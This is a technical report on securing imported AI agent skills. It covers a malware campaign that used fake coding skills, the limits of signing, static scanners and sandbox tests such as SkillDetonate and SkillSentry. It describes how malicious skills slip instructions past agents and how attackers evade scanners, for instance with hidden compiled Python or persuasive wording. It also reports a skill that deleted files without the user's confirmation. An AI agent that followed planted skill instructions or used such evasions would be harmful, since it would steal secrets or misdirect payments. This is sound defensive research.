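|---|---|
| Copies of the fake skills | 413 |
| Bot-made copies of a fake computer game | 50 |
| Real repositories of one developer | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |
| The fake game itself | 1 |

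*TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the TrojanPony campaign did not affect the projects whose skills it copied. Nobody knows how many computers it infected. The fakes spread mainly through GitHub, which lets people publish skills without signing them. The campaign is therefore useful for considering what signatures would have changed, but it isn't an example of anyone breaking a system that required them.

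The 20 real repositories belonged to a developer whose GitHub access token the attacker had stolen. With the token, the attacker could add malware to projects that people had good reason to trust. One had 3,300 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark or a like.

A GitHub token isn't a signing key, so if the developer had signed each release with a key kept on a separate device, and users had checked the signatures, the poisoned versions would have failed. But many projects sign automatically with a key stored among their build service's secrets. The attacker also added a build step that sent those secrets to a Telegram chat, which would have exposed any signing key stored among them.

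Sigstore would have left no long-lived key to steal, but it might not have helped. A build service can obtain Sigstore certificates in the project's name, so an attacker who controls what the service builds can get malicious files signed under the correct identity. The developer could at least have seen in the public log that something had been signed at an odd time.

Stolen accounts are common enough that an importer has to plan for them. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported on a different campaign that used 4,837 stolen accounts.

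Most of TrojanPony needed no stolen credentials. The attacker used an ordinary account, since deleted, to publish look-alike skills, and could have signed them all with its own key. Those signatures would have been valid, but they would have proved only that the account had published the skills.

The trust root protects the importer here. If it contains the original author's key and not the attacker's, the verifier refuses the copy, however convincing it looks. But somebody has to choose the right key to begin with. If a user finds the copy first and adds the attacker's key to the trust root, the verifier will accept any malware signed with that key from then on.

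Popularity and registry listings are both poor guides to that choice. Faisal reports that five of the attacker's repositories reached GitHub's trending list with a combined 2,482 stars, many of which the researchers suspect were bought or came from stolen accounts. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes an operation that disguised more than 800 malicious repositories as skills or as MCP servers, which are programs that provide tools to agents. These repositories appeared over 600 times in public registries and catalogues.

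Each fake skill contained a genuine updater for Notepad++, a popular text editor, with a valid signature. When the updater starts, it loads a code library from its own folder, where the attacker had put a malicious one. The signature covered only the updater, so it gave no assurance about the library, which the signer had never examined.

Directory signatures solve part of this problem. If the signature covered the updater's whole folder, strict verification would detect the added library. Lenient verification would accept it, which is a good reason to avoid lenient verification. But the attacker could also sign a new directory containing both the updater and the library. The importer then has to check who signed the whole directory and ignore any signatures inside it.

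### What NVIDIA examines and what it signs

Even a signer with the right identity and a secure key may not have examined everything. NVIDIA makes this unusually easy to study because it publishes its release procedure:

1. The author writes the skill and a set of evaluation tasks.
2. NVIDIA's evaluation software runs a security scan, looks for duplicates in the catalogue, and has agents try the skill in a sandbox.
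3. The author fixes serious findings from the scan or records why they are acceptable.
4. A reviewer checks whether the skill improved the agents' work.
5. The author completes the skill card.
6. The publisher signs the directory and publishes the signature with it.

Signing last makes sense because the signature then covers the version that users will receive. A signature from before the fixes would fail as soon as the author changed a file. NVIDIA also tells users that signing doesn't prove a skill is safe.

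However, NVIDIA says the release scan runs on only a staged subset of the skill, while the signature by default covers everything except its own file. NVIDIA's list of what the scan skips includes evaluation tasks and results, saved versions, and the folders where JavaScript and Python projects usually keep third-party code. The procedure also disregards findings in the skill card and the benchmark report. Yet on its page about signatures, NVIDIA tells publishers to scan the complete directory before signing.

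There are sensible reasons to exclude some material from the scan. A skill's evaluation tasks may include deliberately suspicious examples, which would trigger the scanner every time. NVIDIA advises authors not to remove test material just to pass a broader scan. None of this suggests that any skill in the catalogue is malicious.

Because the release scan skips some folders, a user can't infer from the signature that the scan covered a given file. For a script in a skipped folder, the signature shows only that the script is the one NVIDIA released. If somebody compromised a product team's repository and put harmful code in such a folder before signing, the scan would miss it and the signature would then protect it from alteration.

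The skill card may be the more interesting gap, because the author completes it after the scan and NVIDIA says the agent loads it alongside the skill. The model may therefore read text that was never scanned, and the scan wouldn't have counted findings in that file anyway. People review the card, which helps, but an instruction aimed at the agent would do as much harm there as in SKILL.md.

NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* says critical and high-severity findings should block a release until someone fixes or formally accepts them. A signed skill can therefore also have a serious problem that its publisher knew about and considered tolerable. The manufacturer may disagree, particularly if the skill will work near its payment system, but it can learn about the problem only by reading the scan report.

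An importer can close most of these gaps. It can rerun the scanner on the complete directory, which NVIDIA says gives broader coverage than the release scan, and accept some false alarms from the test material. It can also verify the full directory in quarantine and then pass on only the files the agent needs. The original signature doesn't match this smaller copy, so the checking service has to record a new hash for it and use that hash at activation.

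Better still, the publisher could sign the scan report as a separate in-toto statement that includes the hash of every file the scanner examined. The importer's software could compare those hashes with the signed directory and find the unexamined files. The importer could then verify that the publisher followed NVIDIA's instruction to sign the exact directory that passed review, which importers currently have to take on trust.

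TrojanPony shows why the scope of an examination matters. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one of the fake skills was still listed on the directory skills.sh on November 29, with passes from three security scanners. Faisal attributes the passes to the scanners reading the skill's written instructions but not the programs that came with it. If a registry had signed the skill because of those passes, the signature would have been valid even though the skill contained malware.

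### Same bytes, different behaviour

The fourth premise can fail even if the signer read every file carefully. A signature can show that the bytes haven't changed, but what they do also depends on the environment they run in. The Notepad++ updater is harmless in its normal folder, but the same bytes install malware when the updater starts in a folder with the wrong library.

A skill depends on its surroundings even more, because a model has to interpret it. For example, SKILL.md in "invoice-reader" might contain the instruction "resolve any mismatch with the supplier's latest details". One model might report the mismatch to a person, while another might look up the details, find the memory entry with the new bank account, and change the payment. The supplier's signature would be equally valid with either model, even though the supplier may have tested the skill only with the first model,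 or only without that memory entry.

NVIDIA tries each skill with real agents before release, which provides some evidence about behaviour that most signers don't have. But NVIDIA chooses the agents and tasks, and the trial mainly measures whether the skill is useful.

### What the manufacturer gains by refusing

Agent A might receive the same two imports in any of four situations: the supplier is honest, its operator is a fraudster, agent B has absorbed a forged email, or a thief has taken over the supplier's account. Signatures expose only the account takeover, and only if the signing key wasn't in the account. In the other three situations, the imports are signed with the supplier's own key, so verification succeeds. A valid signature on the memory entry would show that it came from the supplier, but not that the account number is right.

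Signatures still leave the fraudster worse off. The supplier could plausibly deny having sent unsigned bank details, but now the manufacturer has a record that the supplier's key signed those exact bytes, so the supplier has to either admit sending them or explain how it lost the key. Strangers are also worse off, because a new account name was enough to get back onto ClawHub but isn't enough to get into the manufacturer's trust root.

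A system that accepts only signed skills refuses nearly everything available. In June 2026, NVIDIA's catalogue held 110 signed skills, while the public registries listed hundreds of thousands of skills. Some registries show who uploaded a skill, but NVIDIA notes that far fewer let users verify the skill itself after downloading it. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an operating system for agents, lists strict whitelists and frozen versions among the drawbacks of being unable to verify other people's skills, because these measures shut agents out of open collections. Someone who needs an unsigned skill that works well will be tempted to turn off the signature check.

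A company can avoid much of this by signing skills itself. If an employee wants an unsigned community skill, the security team can examine a copy in quarantine, remove what the agent doesn't need, and sign the result with the company's own key. The agents' verifier then needs to trust only that key and the keys of a few suppliers. The signature identifies the people who examined the skill, not its original author, who may remain unknown. Those people can say exactly which files they read and which tests they ran.

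## Static checks and what they miss

A static check examines the quarantined files without running them. It is the easiest way for the manufacturer to start finding out what "invoice-reader" does, which a valid signature doesn't show.

### Five methods on one small script

Suppose "invoice-reader" contains a second script, which converts foreign invoices into euros. Three of its lines matter here:

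```python
key = os.environ["RATES_KEY"]
reply = requests.get("https://rates.example/usd", headers={"Key": key})
total = amount * float(reply.text)
```

The first line reads an access key from the environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. The second sends the key to an exchange-rate service and receives the current rate, and the third does the multiplication. The script is harmless because the key belongs to that service, but code that steals keys can look much the same.

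Pattern rules search the text for suspicious strings. A rule that looks for `os.environ` and `requests.get` in the same file would flag this script. It would also flag a comment warning against combining the two, and miss a script that did the same thing with a different library.

Syntax-tree analysis first parses the script into the structure Python itself uses: an assignment, a function call with two arguments, a multiplication. Comments aren't part of this tree, so they can't cause false alarms. The analysis can also recognise the call if the script imports `requests` under another name.

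Data-flow analysis follows values through the program. It marks `key` as secret in the first line, follows it into the second, and reports that the script sends a secret to rates.example. If the script read the key but sent only the invoice amount, this method would report nothing, while the pattern rule would still flag the script. But without a list of permitted destinations, the analysis can't determine whether rates.example is allowed to receive the key.

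A capability comparison infers which permissions the script needs and compares them with the ones the manifest requests. This script needs to read environment variables and contact a host. If the manifest requests access only to the invoice folder, the check reports two violations. The author can resolve both by adding the permissions to the manifest, so the method mainly ensures that the manifest is accurate. The operator still has to decide whether an invoice reader should have those permissions.

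All four methods are weak on SKILL.md because it is ordinary prose, so many scanners use a language model to judge it. The model can read "convert foreign totals into euros", check that the script does this, and clear the instruction. It could also detect that an instruction to email every invoice to an outside address is unrelated to the skill's purpose. *Technical Report* warns that simple prompts to a model aren't enough for this. The model also has to rely on explanations that the skill's author wrote.

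Many scanners combine several methods. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine and found that five use only rules and program analysis, one uses only a model, and three use both.

### SkillFortify

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a tool built mainly around the capability comparison. The attacker in its threat model can publish skills with any content and any declared permissions, replace or suppress packages on their way to the user, and alter registry entries. The attacker can't sign with somebody else's key or break out of a correctly built sandbox. Bhardwaj proves that no other attacker who can be described in the model's terms could achieve more. This makes the threat model demanding, but it doesn't prove that SkillFortify catches such an attacker.

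The static analysis has three phases:

1. SkillFortify extracts commands, web addresses, environment variables and code blocks from the skill and infers the permissions they need. It distinguishes eight kinds of resource, such as files, the network and the shell, and four levels of access: none < read < write < admin. A web address, for example, implies at least read access to the network.
2. It searches for dangerous patterns known from earlier attacks and applies a simple data-flow rule.
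3. If the skill declares its capabilities, SkillFortify compares them with the inferred ones.

Let *I*(*r*) be the inferred level for resource *r* and *D*(*r*) the declared level. The violations are then

*V* = {*r* : *I*(*r*) > *D*(*r*)}.

For the currency script, *I* is "read" for both the environment and the network. If the manifest declares neither, *V* contains both.

Bhardwaj proves that if *V* is empty, no run of the skill exceeds its declared permissions. The proof covers only the operations that SkillFortify extracts. It excludes commands that a script assembles while running and anything a model decides to do after reading the instructions. Bhardwaj states that the theorem concerns permissions and doesn't guarantee that the tool detects malware.

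SkillFortify also handles skills that depend on other skills. For example, "invoice-reader" might need version 2.0 or later of a skill called "pdf-text", but version 2.1 requires network access, which the manufacturer forbids. SkillFortify builds a graph of the available versions and their requirements, and turns each version into a yes-or-no variable. It then adds conditions that at most one version of each skill is chosen, every requirement is met, no chosen pair conflicts, and no chosen version needs a forbidden permission. A solver looks for a combination that satisfies all of them, and in this example it chooses version 2.0 of "pdf-text".

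SkillFortify records the chosen versions and their hashes in a lockfile, and treats any file with a different hash as tampered with. Resolving 1,000 skills took a median of 27 milliseconds. The lockfile check may be the most dependable part of the tool because comparing versions and hashes doesn't require recognising an attack.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify's detection on a purpose-built benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, divided equally among Claude Code skills, OpenClaw skills and MCP server configurations. A program generated all of them, using 13 types of attack for the malicious ones. SkillFortify flagged 250 of the malicious skills and none of the harmless ones, for an F1 score of 96.15%.

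F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged skills that are malicious, with recall *R*, the share of malicious skills that the tool flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 2 × 1 × 0.926 / 1.926 ≈ 0.96.

It is low if either precision or recall is low.

Twelve of the 20 misses were skills with deceptive names, including all eight that took the name of a private skill. A scanner can't detect these from the files alone, but the signature check from the previous section could, because it compares the name and signer with those the operator requested. The data-flow rule caught no additional skills on this benchmark. It fired 44 times, always on a skill that the pattern rules had already flagged.

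An F1 score on a benchmark where half the skills are malicious is a poor guide to performance on a marketplace, where harmless skills vastly outnumber malicious ones. SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but that result is statistically compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 1.4%. If 0.16% of the skills in a registry of 100,000 were malicious, the share Liu and colleagues confirmed, SkillFortify would catch about 148 of the 160 malicious skills. At a false-positive rate of 1.4%, it would also flag about 1,400 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged skills would be malicious.

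The false-positive rate can be far higher than that. *PyCache Trap* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested SkillFortify on 500 attacks and 200 harmless skills from official repositories and vetted websites. SkillFortify flagged 8.6% of the attacks and 50% of the harmless skills, so in this test a skill it flagged was more likely to be harmless than a skill it passed.

The comparison is harsh in one respect, since these attacks were designed to get past scanners and some of them were in images. The false alarms are harder to excuse, because Bhardwaj had generated the harmless skills to contain nothing suspicious, while real ones often start other programs and contact the network. Even among real skills, the false-alarm rate varies a lot. SkillFortify flagged only 3 of another 100 that Liao and colleagues had selected as clean starting material for their attacks.

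### Scanning on ClawHub

ClawHub has had VirusTotal scan every uploaded skill since February 2026. According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub automatically approves skills that VirusTotal's language model classifies as benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily, which can catch files that were added to lists of known malware after an earlier scan.

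Publishers can appeal false alarms, according to PCQuest's *AI agent skills are quietly becoming a major security risk*. OpenClaw's maintainers warned from the start that a well-hidden prompt injection might get through. Users can still install a skill despite a warning that it is suspicious.

By June, ClawHub had added a second scanner. Trail of Bits describes it as a custom prompt for a language model, GPT 5.5 by default. VirusTotal has meanwhile examined many more skills, and its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) follows up on its October analysis of 35,878 skills.

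### When a scanner finds nothing

Malicious skills can pass a scan, so a user who sees a clean result may wrongly conclude that a skill is harmless. Trail of Bits tested this by writing four openly malicious skills. At least one got past each system the company tried: ClawHub's two scanners, an open-source scanner from Cisco, and the three scanners used by the directory skills.sh. Three of the skills took less than an hour to devise and build. The fourth took a few hours because its wording needed trial and error.

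Four handmade skills can't provide a detection rate, but Ji and colleagues measured one. They took 622 real malicious skills and altered them in two ways that preserved the harmful behaviour. One mainly changed the appearance of the suspicious parts, and the other moved the harmful content to where scanners don't look. The table shows how many of the skills each checker detected:

| Checker | Unaltered | Appearance changed | Content moved |
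|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| An agent asked whether the skill is malicious | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% |

Cisco's scanner was the best static scanner in the study before the alterations. It was also the one the researchers used to tune the first alteration, so it may have done worse than a scanner they had never seen. But anyone can download Cisco's scanner and tune alterations against it in the same way.

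The starting figure of 98.6% also warrants some caution because the 622 skills come from *MalSkillBench*, where most of the real malicious skills use a fake prerequisite.

Other scanners have the same problem as Cisco's. In a larger experiment with 1,613 malicious skills and eight scanners, moving the content got at least 90% of the previously flagged skills past every scanner, although the two scanners that rely most on a model were tested on only a sample of 100. Ji and colleagues also altered ordinary skills in the same ways and found no measurable loss of usefulness when two coding agents used them on 87 tasks, so a user might not notice that a skill had been altered.

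How much a clean result lowers the risk depends on the scanner's detection rate. For a rough calculation, suppose one skill in 625 is malicious (the 0.16% share again) and the scanner never flags a harmless skill. If it detects 98.6% of malicious skills, about one in 45,000 of the skills that pass is malicious. If attackers have altered their skills and it detects only 10.1%, about one in 700 is malicious, which is hardly better than before the scan. The user sees the same green tick in both cases and usually can't tell which applies.

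Keeping a scanner's rules secret would make this kind of tuning harder, but it wouldn't help if all scanners fail to inspect the same files. Liao and colleagues adapted malicious skills to get past one scanner, then tried them on others. Cisco's scanner let through 94–100% of them. Another let through only 10–62%, but it was reacting to suspicious wording in the descriptions and hadn't recognised the harmful code either.

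### Inspecting one set of bytes and using another

Most of these failures have a common cause: the scanner inspects one set of bytes and the agent uses another. Liao and colleagues call this the inspection–execution gap and define it formally. Let *S* be a skill, *V*(*S*) the part the scanner inspects, and *E*(*S*, *u*) the code that actually runs when the agent performs task *u*. A scanner is sound in their sense if

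accept(*V*(*S*)) ⇒ *E*(*S*, *u*) ∈ Recon(*V*(*S*)),

where Recon(*V*(*S*)) is the set of programs that the scanner can derive from what it inspected. If it accepts a skill and something outside that set runs, the approval was for different code.

Python, for example, compiles a script before running it and often saves the result to avoid repeating the work. A skill can include such a compiled file, and Python may run it instead of the source code next to it. In that case, a person or scanner that reads only the source can approve the skill without checking the code that runs.

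Liao and colleagues built 100 skills with harmless source code and compiled code that did not match it, and reworded the descriptions when a scanner raised a warning. Seven scanners let through 94–100% of these skills. The few warnings concerned only the wording or the presence of compiled files, and none identified the hidden behaviour. The researchers also gave the skills to a working agent, using four of the scanners to screen them first. Depending on the scanner, 76 to 83 of the 100 skills passed and ran the hidden code.

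Scanners leave things out to avoid false alarms, but also because examining every file costs money and a large skill may not fit in the context of the model that judges it. Ji and colleagues found that every scanner they surveyed omitted something, whether a directory, a file type or the end of a long text.

Two of the nine scanners read only SKILL.md. One of them, listed in the study as Qualixar, appears to be SkillFortify. If so, SkillFortify would have missed the currency script, which is in a separate file.

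Two of the failures have other causes. Changing a skill's appearance defeats pattern rules even when the scanner reads the whole file. The explanatory text in Trail of Bits' fourth skill misled model-based scanners, although the malicious part was in plain view. Cisco's scanner, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported three minor findings and rated the skill safe. Stronger models released since may be harder to fool, but Trail of Bits notes that cost pushes scanner operators towards weak models.

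### Closing the gap

An agent could read or run bytes that the scanner has not inspected. A system can close this gap by inspecting more or by limiting what the agent can access.

A registry can reject file types that its scanner can't inspect. ClawHub accepts only listed file types and excludes compiled programs and archives. Trail of Bits considers this a significant obstacle for attackers that barely affects legitimate skills. ThreatRoundup reports that each of the TrojanPony fakes contained a Windows program, so such a rule would have stopped them without the scanner having to recognise any malware.

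Trail of Bits found that Cisco's scanner ignored hidden files and treated some file types as opaque, so it contributed a similar strict mode. Trail of Bits says this mode does not protect against the skill with the persuasive explanation, because that skill follows the format perfectly.

The scanner should inspect everything that remains, including hidden files and files that SKILL.md doesn't mention. It also needs a third verdict, besides "pass" and "fail", for files it skipped or couldn't finish scanning. The checking service can find these files by comparing hashes, as it does with a publisher's signed scan report, and keep them in quarantine.

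Compiled files need a different approach because judging them directly is error-prone. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a comparison of skill scanners, describes Cisco's scanner as now inspecting compiled Python. In Liao and colleagues' tests, a check that analysed the compiled code itself caught all 100 substitutions but also flagged 17 of 100 legitimate compiled files. Their own defence rebuilds the file instead:

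1. It finds the source code that belongs to the compiled file.
2. It compiles this source with the same version of Python.
3. It compares the two results, ignoring harmless differences such as file names and line numbers.
4. If they differ, it rejects the skill.

This caught all 100 substitutions and took about two milliseconds per skill. It accepted all 86 legitimate compiled files that came with their source. The other 14 had no source to compile, so the full system blocked them.

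Even more simply, an importer can delete every compiled Python file and let Python make new ones from the inspected source. When Liao and colleagues replaced the supplied files this way, the hidden code disappeared from all 99 skills in the test. The checking service then has to record a new hash, as it does for any altered copy. This is easy with Python because anyone can repeat the compilation. The importer can only refuse a Windows program that comes without source code.

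Rebuilding shows that the compiled file matches the source, but the source may itself be malicious. Liao and colleagues add further checks to judge the source, and their whole system detected 92.8% of 500 attacks while flagging 10% of 200 harmless skills.

Even perfect coverage wouldn't help with the supplier's memory entry, since an honest notice and a fraudulent one can be identical.

### What static checks are still good for

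Static checks are fast enough to run on every import and to repeat whenever the rules improve. SkillFortify scans all 540 skills in its benchmark in about 0.3 seconds. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Cisco's scanner, which can call a language model, took 21 seconds per skill, compared with 153 seconds for SkillDetonate, the sandbox they built.

Static checks also catch known malware and copies of it. When one publisher uploads hundreds of malicious skills, a rule written to catch the first may stop many of the others. The attacker can alter the skills and try again, but that takes some work.

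Static checks are most reliable for policy violations, where the author's intentions don't matter. A simple program can check whether a skill contains a compiled program or a file that isn't on its signed list. Checking whether the skill's script mentions a host that the manifest doesn't list is nearly as easy, as long as the address appears in the text. For "invoice-reader", the manufacturer might allow only text files and Python source, with the exchange-rate service as the only outside host.

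Heuristic warnings need more care, because legitimate skills often look suspicious. Anthropic's official skills for Office documents contain a script that loads low-level code into another program, apparently to get around a restriction in Anthropic's own sandbox. Trail of Bits found it hard to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious.

Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran NVIDIA's scanner without its optional model on a small company's 53 skills. It flagged 39 and advised against installing 15, almost all of them official plugins. If the company had let the scanner block skills automatically, it would have lost much of its standard toolkit. Users who see this many false alarms may also stop reading the warnings.

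The manufacturer could therefore automatically reject imports that match known malware or clearly violate policy, and send heuristic warnings to a person. If the checks find nothing, the skill stays in quarantine and goes on to the sandbox test.

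## Sandbox tests and what they can show

In the sandbox test, a separate agent with access to fake secrets uses "invoice-reader" on made-up invoices. The sandbox logs which programs start, which files they open and which hosts they contact. The manufacturer then compares this log with what reading invoices should require.

### The model is part of the test

Testing the skill's script by itself is ordinary software testing, because the same script usually produces the same result from the same invoice. SKILL.md has no effect until a model reads it and acts on it, so the result of a test depends on the model, the task and the environment as well as the skill. The result can also differ between runs with the same setup, because models generate text partly at random.

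For example, a sandbox run doesn't test the instruction to "resolve any mismatch" if every test invoice matches its order. If one doesn't match, the test model may resolve the mismatch differently from agent A's model. A clean log shows only how one model handled a few invoices on one occasion.

A single run also uses only a small part of what most skills can do. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran all but three of 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp.com, without first picking out the suspicious ones. Half contained evidence that they could use a shell, but the sandbox recorded shell use for only about one in twelve. Some of that use may have come from the agent rather than the skill, since in a smaller set of tests the agent always used a shell without the skill too.

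When Pandey and colleagues repeated 89 of their scans, 84% gave the same verdict as before. Each scan combined a sandbox run with a static check by a model, so the static check may have caused some of the changed verdicts.

### SkillDetonate step by step

Ji and colleagues, who showed how badly static scanners do on altered skills, built SkillDetonate to judge a skill by its effects instead of its appearance. It works as follows:

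1. It starts an unmodified agent in an isolated container and has it use the skill. In the experiments this was opencode, an open-source coding agent, with a DeepSeek model, but an operator can substitute another.
2. It places a layer between the agent and the file system that answers every request to open a file. The skill's own files open normally. For a file on a list of sensitive ones, such as login keys, the layer returns a marker like "#data7" in place of the contents. Any other file appears not to exist.
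3. It records the requests that programs make to the operating system, and builds a graph of which process read or wrote which file.
4. It follows the sensitive data through this graph. Once a process has read a sensitive file, everything it writes afterwards counts as sensitive, and so does the output of any process that reads those files.
5. It follows the data through the model's context as well. The model has seen only "#data7", so if that marker appears in a later command or message, the data must have come from that file.
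6. It watches for instructions that appear only at run time. If the skill writes a new instruction file into its own directory, SkillDetonate feeds the file back into the same session, and the agent carries it out as if it had come with the skill.
7. It applies two rules to everything it has recorded, and reports the skill as malicious if either is broken.

The confidentiality rule forbids data from a sensitive file to reach any host that the operator hasn't listed as trusted. If *S* is the set of sensitive files and *H* the set of trusted hosts, a violation is a path in the graph

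*s* → … → *h*, where *s* ∈ *S* and *h* ∉ *H*.

The integrity rule treats the skill as untrusted. After reading the skill, the agent may write only to permitted directories and may not install or run programs from untrusted sources.

Suppose a bad version of "invoice-reader" has one script that reads the mailbox password and writes it to a compressed file, and another that uploads the file. Searching the outgoing traffic for the password would find nothing, but SkillDetonate can still connect the password file to the first script, the compressed file, the second script and the outside host. Because it traces these connections, it doesn't need to decrypt network traffic. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes SandyClaw, a commercial skill sandbox that does decrypt traffic to see what data is leaving.

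Tracking whole processes is less precise than tracking individual bytes. A script that reads a password for a good reason and later uploads an unrelated file would appear to be uploading the password.

The rules also depend on the operator's lists. If the currency script from the previous section kept its access key in a protected file, sending the key to rates.example would count as a violation until the operator listed that host. The sandbox can show that the script sends the key there, but someone has to decide whether to allow it.

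Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate with each of two parts removed in turn. Without data tracking, it caught almost as many malicious skills, but the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, because many harmless skills touch a sensitive file or use the network. Without the step that feeds new instructions back, it caught 30% of the skills that unpack their instructions while running, down from 95.3%.

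### How many malicious skills it catches

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on a synthetic benchmark and on malicious skills found in the wild. They altered both sets in the two ways described in the previous section, and altered the benchmark in a third way taken from an unrelated study.

| SkillDetonate flagged | Unaltered | Appearance changed | Content moved | Unrelated alteration | Average |
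|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious benchmark skills | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Malicious skills from the wild | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | not tested | 87.3% |
| Harmless benchmark skills | 2% | 4% | 0% | not tested | 2.0% |

The 97% detection rate in the paper's abstract is the benchmark average without the unrelated alteration, and the 94.8% in the table is the average with it. For someone importing skills from a public registry, the 87.3% is more relevant than either.

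Even that figure may be slightly too high. The wild collection originally had 703 skills, but Ji and colleagues kept only the 622 whose harmful effect they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed the other 81, its detection rate would have been about 77%.

There is less evidence on false alarms. The 2% rate comes from three alarms on 150 harmless test cases, apparently 50 benchmark skills in three versions each. Ji and colleagues didn't measure the rate on ordinary skills from a registry.

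Cisco's static scanner is much faster than SkillDetonate and caught more of the unaltered wild skills. SkillDetonate needs about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill, so it makes sense to run the static scanner first and use the sandbox for skills the scanner doesn't flag.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* measures more directly what a sandbox adds. Its test set has 80 malicious and 60 presumably harmless skills. The same group of models judged each skill several times with different evidence:

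| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and sandbox log | 63 | 5 |
| Files, sandbox log and static findings | 68 | 5 |

The log helped most in clearing harmless skills. Many of them look alarming when read, but the log showed that nothing alarming happened when they ran. The study ran each skill only once in the sandbox, for at most 300 seconds, and didn't include skills designed to evade this system.

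### SkillSentry's four runs

An action can be normal for one skill and suspicious for another, and an agent may do something questionable without any skill telling it to. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, therefore ask whether the skill caused an effect and whether the effect exceeded what the skill was advertised to do. Their tool, also called SkillSentry, proceeds in six steps:

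1. It writes a "capability contract" based on the skill's description, the user's inputs and the operator's policy. The contract lists the files, operations and outputs that the advertised task requires. A skill can't extend it just by requesting more permissions.
2. It searches the skill's files for anything that might go beyond the contract and writes a test plan for each suspicion. A model then discards any plan that the files don't support.
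3. It builds two simulated environments. The ordinary world contains only what the task needs. The "honey world" also contains a decoy chosen for the suspicion, such as a fake password file. If a run shows that some other condition is missing, the next test can add it.
4. It runs the same task in both worlds, with and without the skill.
5. It removes effects that also occurred without the skill, and checks that the remaining ones really happened. Failed attempts don't count, and neither does the agent's own account of what it did.
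6. It asks whether the advertised task needed the remaining effects. If so, it doesn't count them as violations.

For a malicious "invoice-reader", the four runs might look like this:

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | Reads the invoice | Reads the invoice, runs the extraction script |
| Honey world | Reads the invoice | Reads the invoice, runs the extraction script, sends the fake password to an outside host |

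Let *E*(*w*, 1) be the completed effects in world *w* with the skill, *E*(*w*, 0) those without it, and *C* the effects that the contract allows. The violations are then

*V* = {*e* : *e* ∈ *E*(*w*, 1), *e* ∉ *E*(*w*, 0) and *e* ∉ *C*, for either world *w*}.

Here *V* contains only the transfer of the password. Running the script is also an effect of the skill, but the contract allows it.

A real skill called "oura-briefing" was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed, and a model that reviewed the skill's files accepted that description. When SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and withheld confirmation, the skill deleted them anyway. The decoys stayed in place when the agent did the same task without the skill.

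SkillSentry caught 96.1% and 94.7% of the harmful skills in two benchmarks that also include harmless ones, with false-positive rates of 4.2% and 2.3%. When researchers altered skills to evade scanners, its detection rate fell to 76% for one kind of alteration, and its false-positive rate rose to 18% for another. In a sample of 200 skills from one of the benchmarks, SkillSentry took about two minutes and 195,000 tokens per skill, nearly 14 times as many tokens as SkillDetonate used in its own tests.

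The test plans were essential. When Li, Ying and colleagues ran skills without first searching the files for suspicions, detection on the two benchmarks fell to 8% and 4%. The samples were probably small, since the percentages are round, but the drop is too large for that to matter much. When the researchers left out the runs without the skill, the average false-positive rate rose from 3.2% to 10%.

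Pandey and colleagues' results also suggest that sandbox runs complement static checks but can't replace them. Their static check flagged 303 skills as threats and their sandbox run flagged 44, with only 11 skills flagged by both. The sandbox results are hard to interpret, though, because they rest on three kinds of finding, two of which are known to cause false alarms.

The contract also has a weakness, because it is based partly on the skill author's description. If the author described "invoice-reader" as an assistant that reads and pays invoices, making payments would seem to be part of the task. The operator's policy has to prohibit payments.

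### NVIDIA's test of usefulness

NVIDIA's *Tier 3* describes a comparison that looks similar but mainly measures whether a skill improves an agent's work. An agent attempts each task twice in separate sandboxes, once with the skill and once without it, using the same model and prompt. Some tasks are negative cases, in which the agent should not use the skill.

NVIDIA scores each attempt on five dimensions: security, correctness, discoverability (whether the agent loads the skill when it should), effectiveness and efficiency. The difference between the two scores is the "Skill Lift". If the agent never loads the skill in tasks that call for it, the result is "inconclusive".

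In August 2026 NVIDIA published results for more than 300 of its own skills, which it had tested with Claude Code and Codex. The average correctness score rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, while the security score went from 97 to 98. For 85% of the skills, the agents attempted each task only once, so the averages are more reliable than the scores of individual skills.

The skills clearly helped with these tasks, but a high security score is weak evidence that a skill is harmless. The test uses fixed rules to check the log for risky commands, such as uploads, and unlike SkillSentry, it doesn't build decoys around suspicious passages. The tasks also come with the skill, so a malicious author could supply ones that never involve the harmful part. The manufacturer should therefore write its own tasks.

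The passing rule is also lenient in one respect. NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* requires every dimension to pass for at least one supported agent. By that wording, a skill could fail on security with Codex and still pass overall because of its results with Claude Code.

The manufacturer still has good reason to measure a skill's usefulness. If agent A reads invoices just as well without "invoice-reader", there is no point in risking the import.

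### Most alarms would be false

Suppose a registry ran SkillDetonate on all 98,380 skills from the January 2026 audit, of which Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 as malicious. With a detection rate of 87.3% and a false-positive rate of 2%, it could expect

157 × 0.873 ≈ 137 true alarms and

98,223 × 0.02 ≈ 1,964 false ones.

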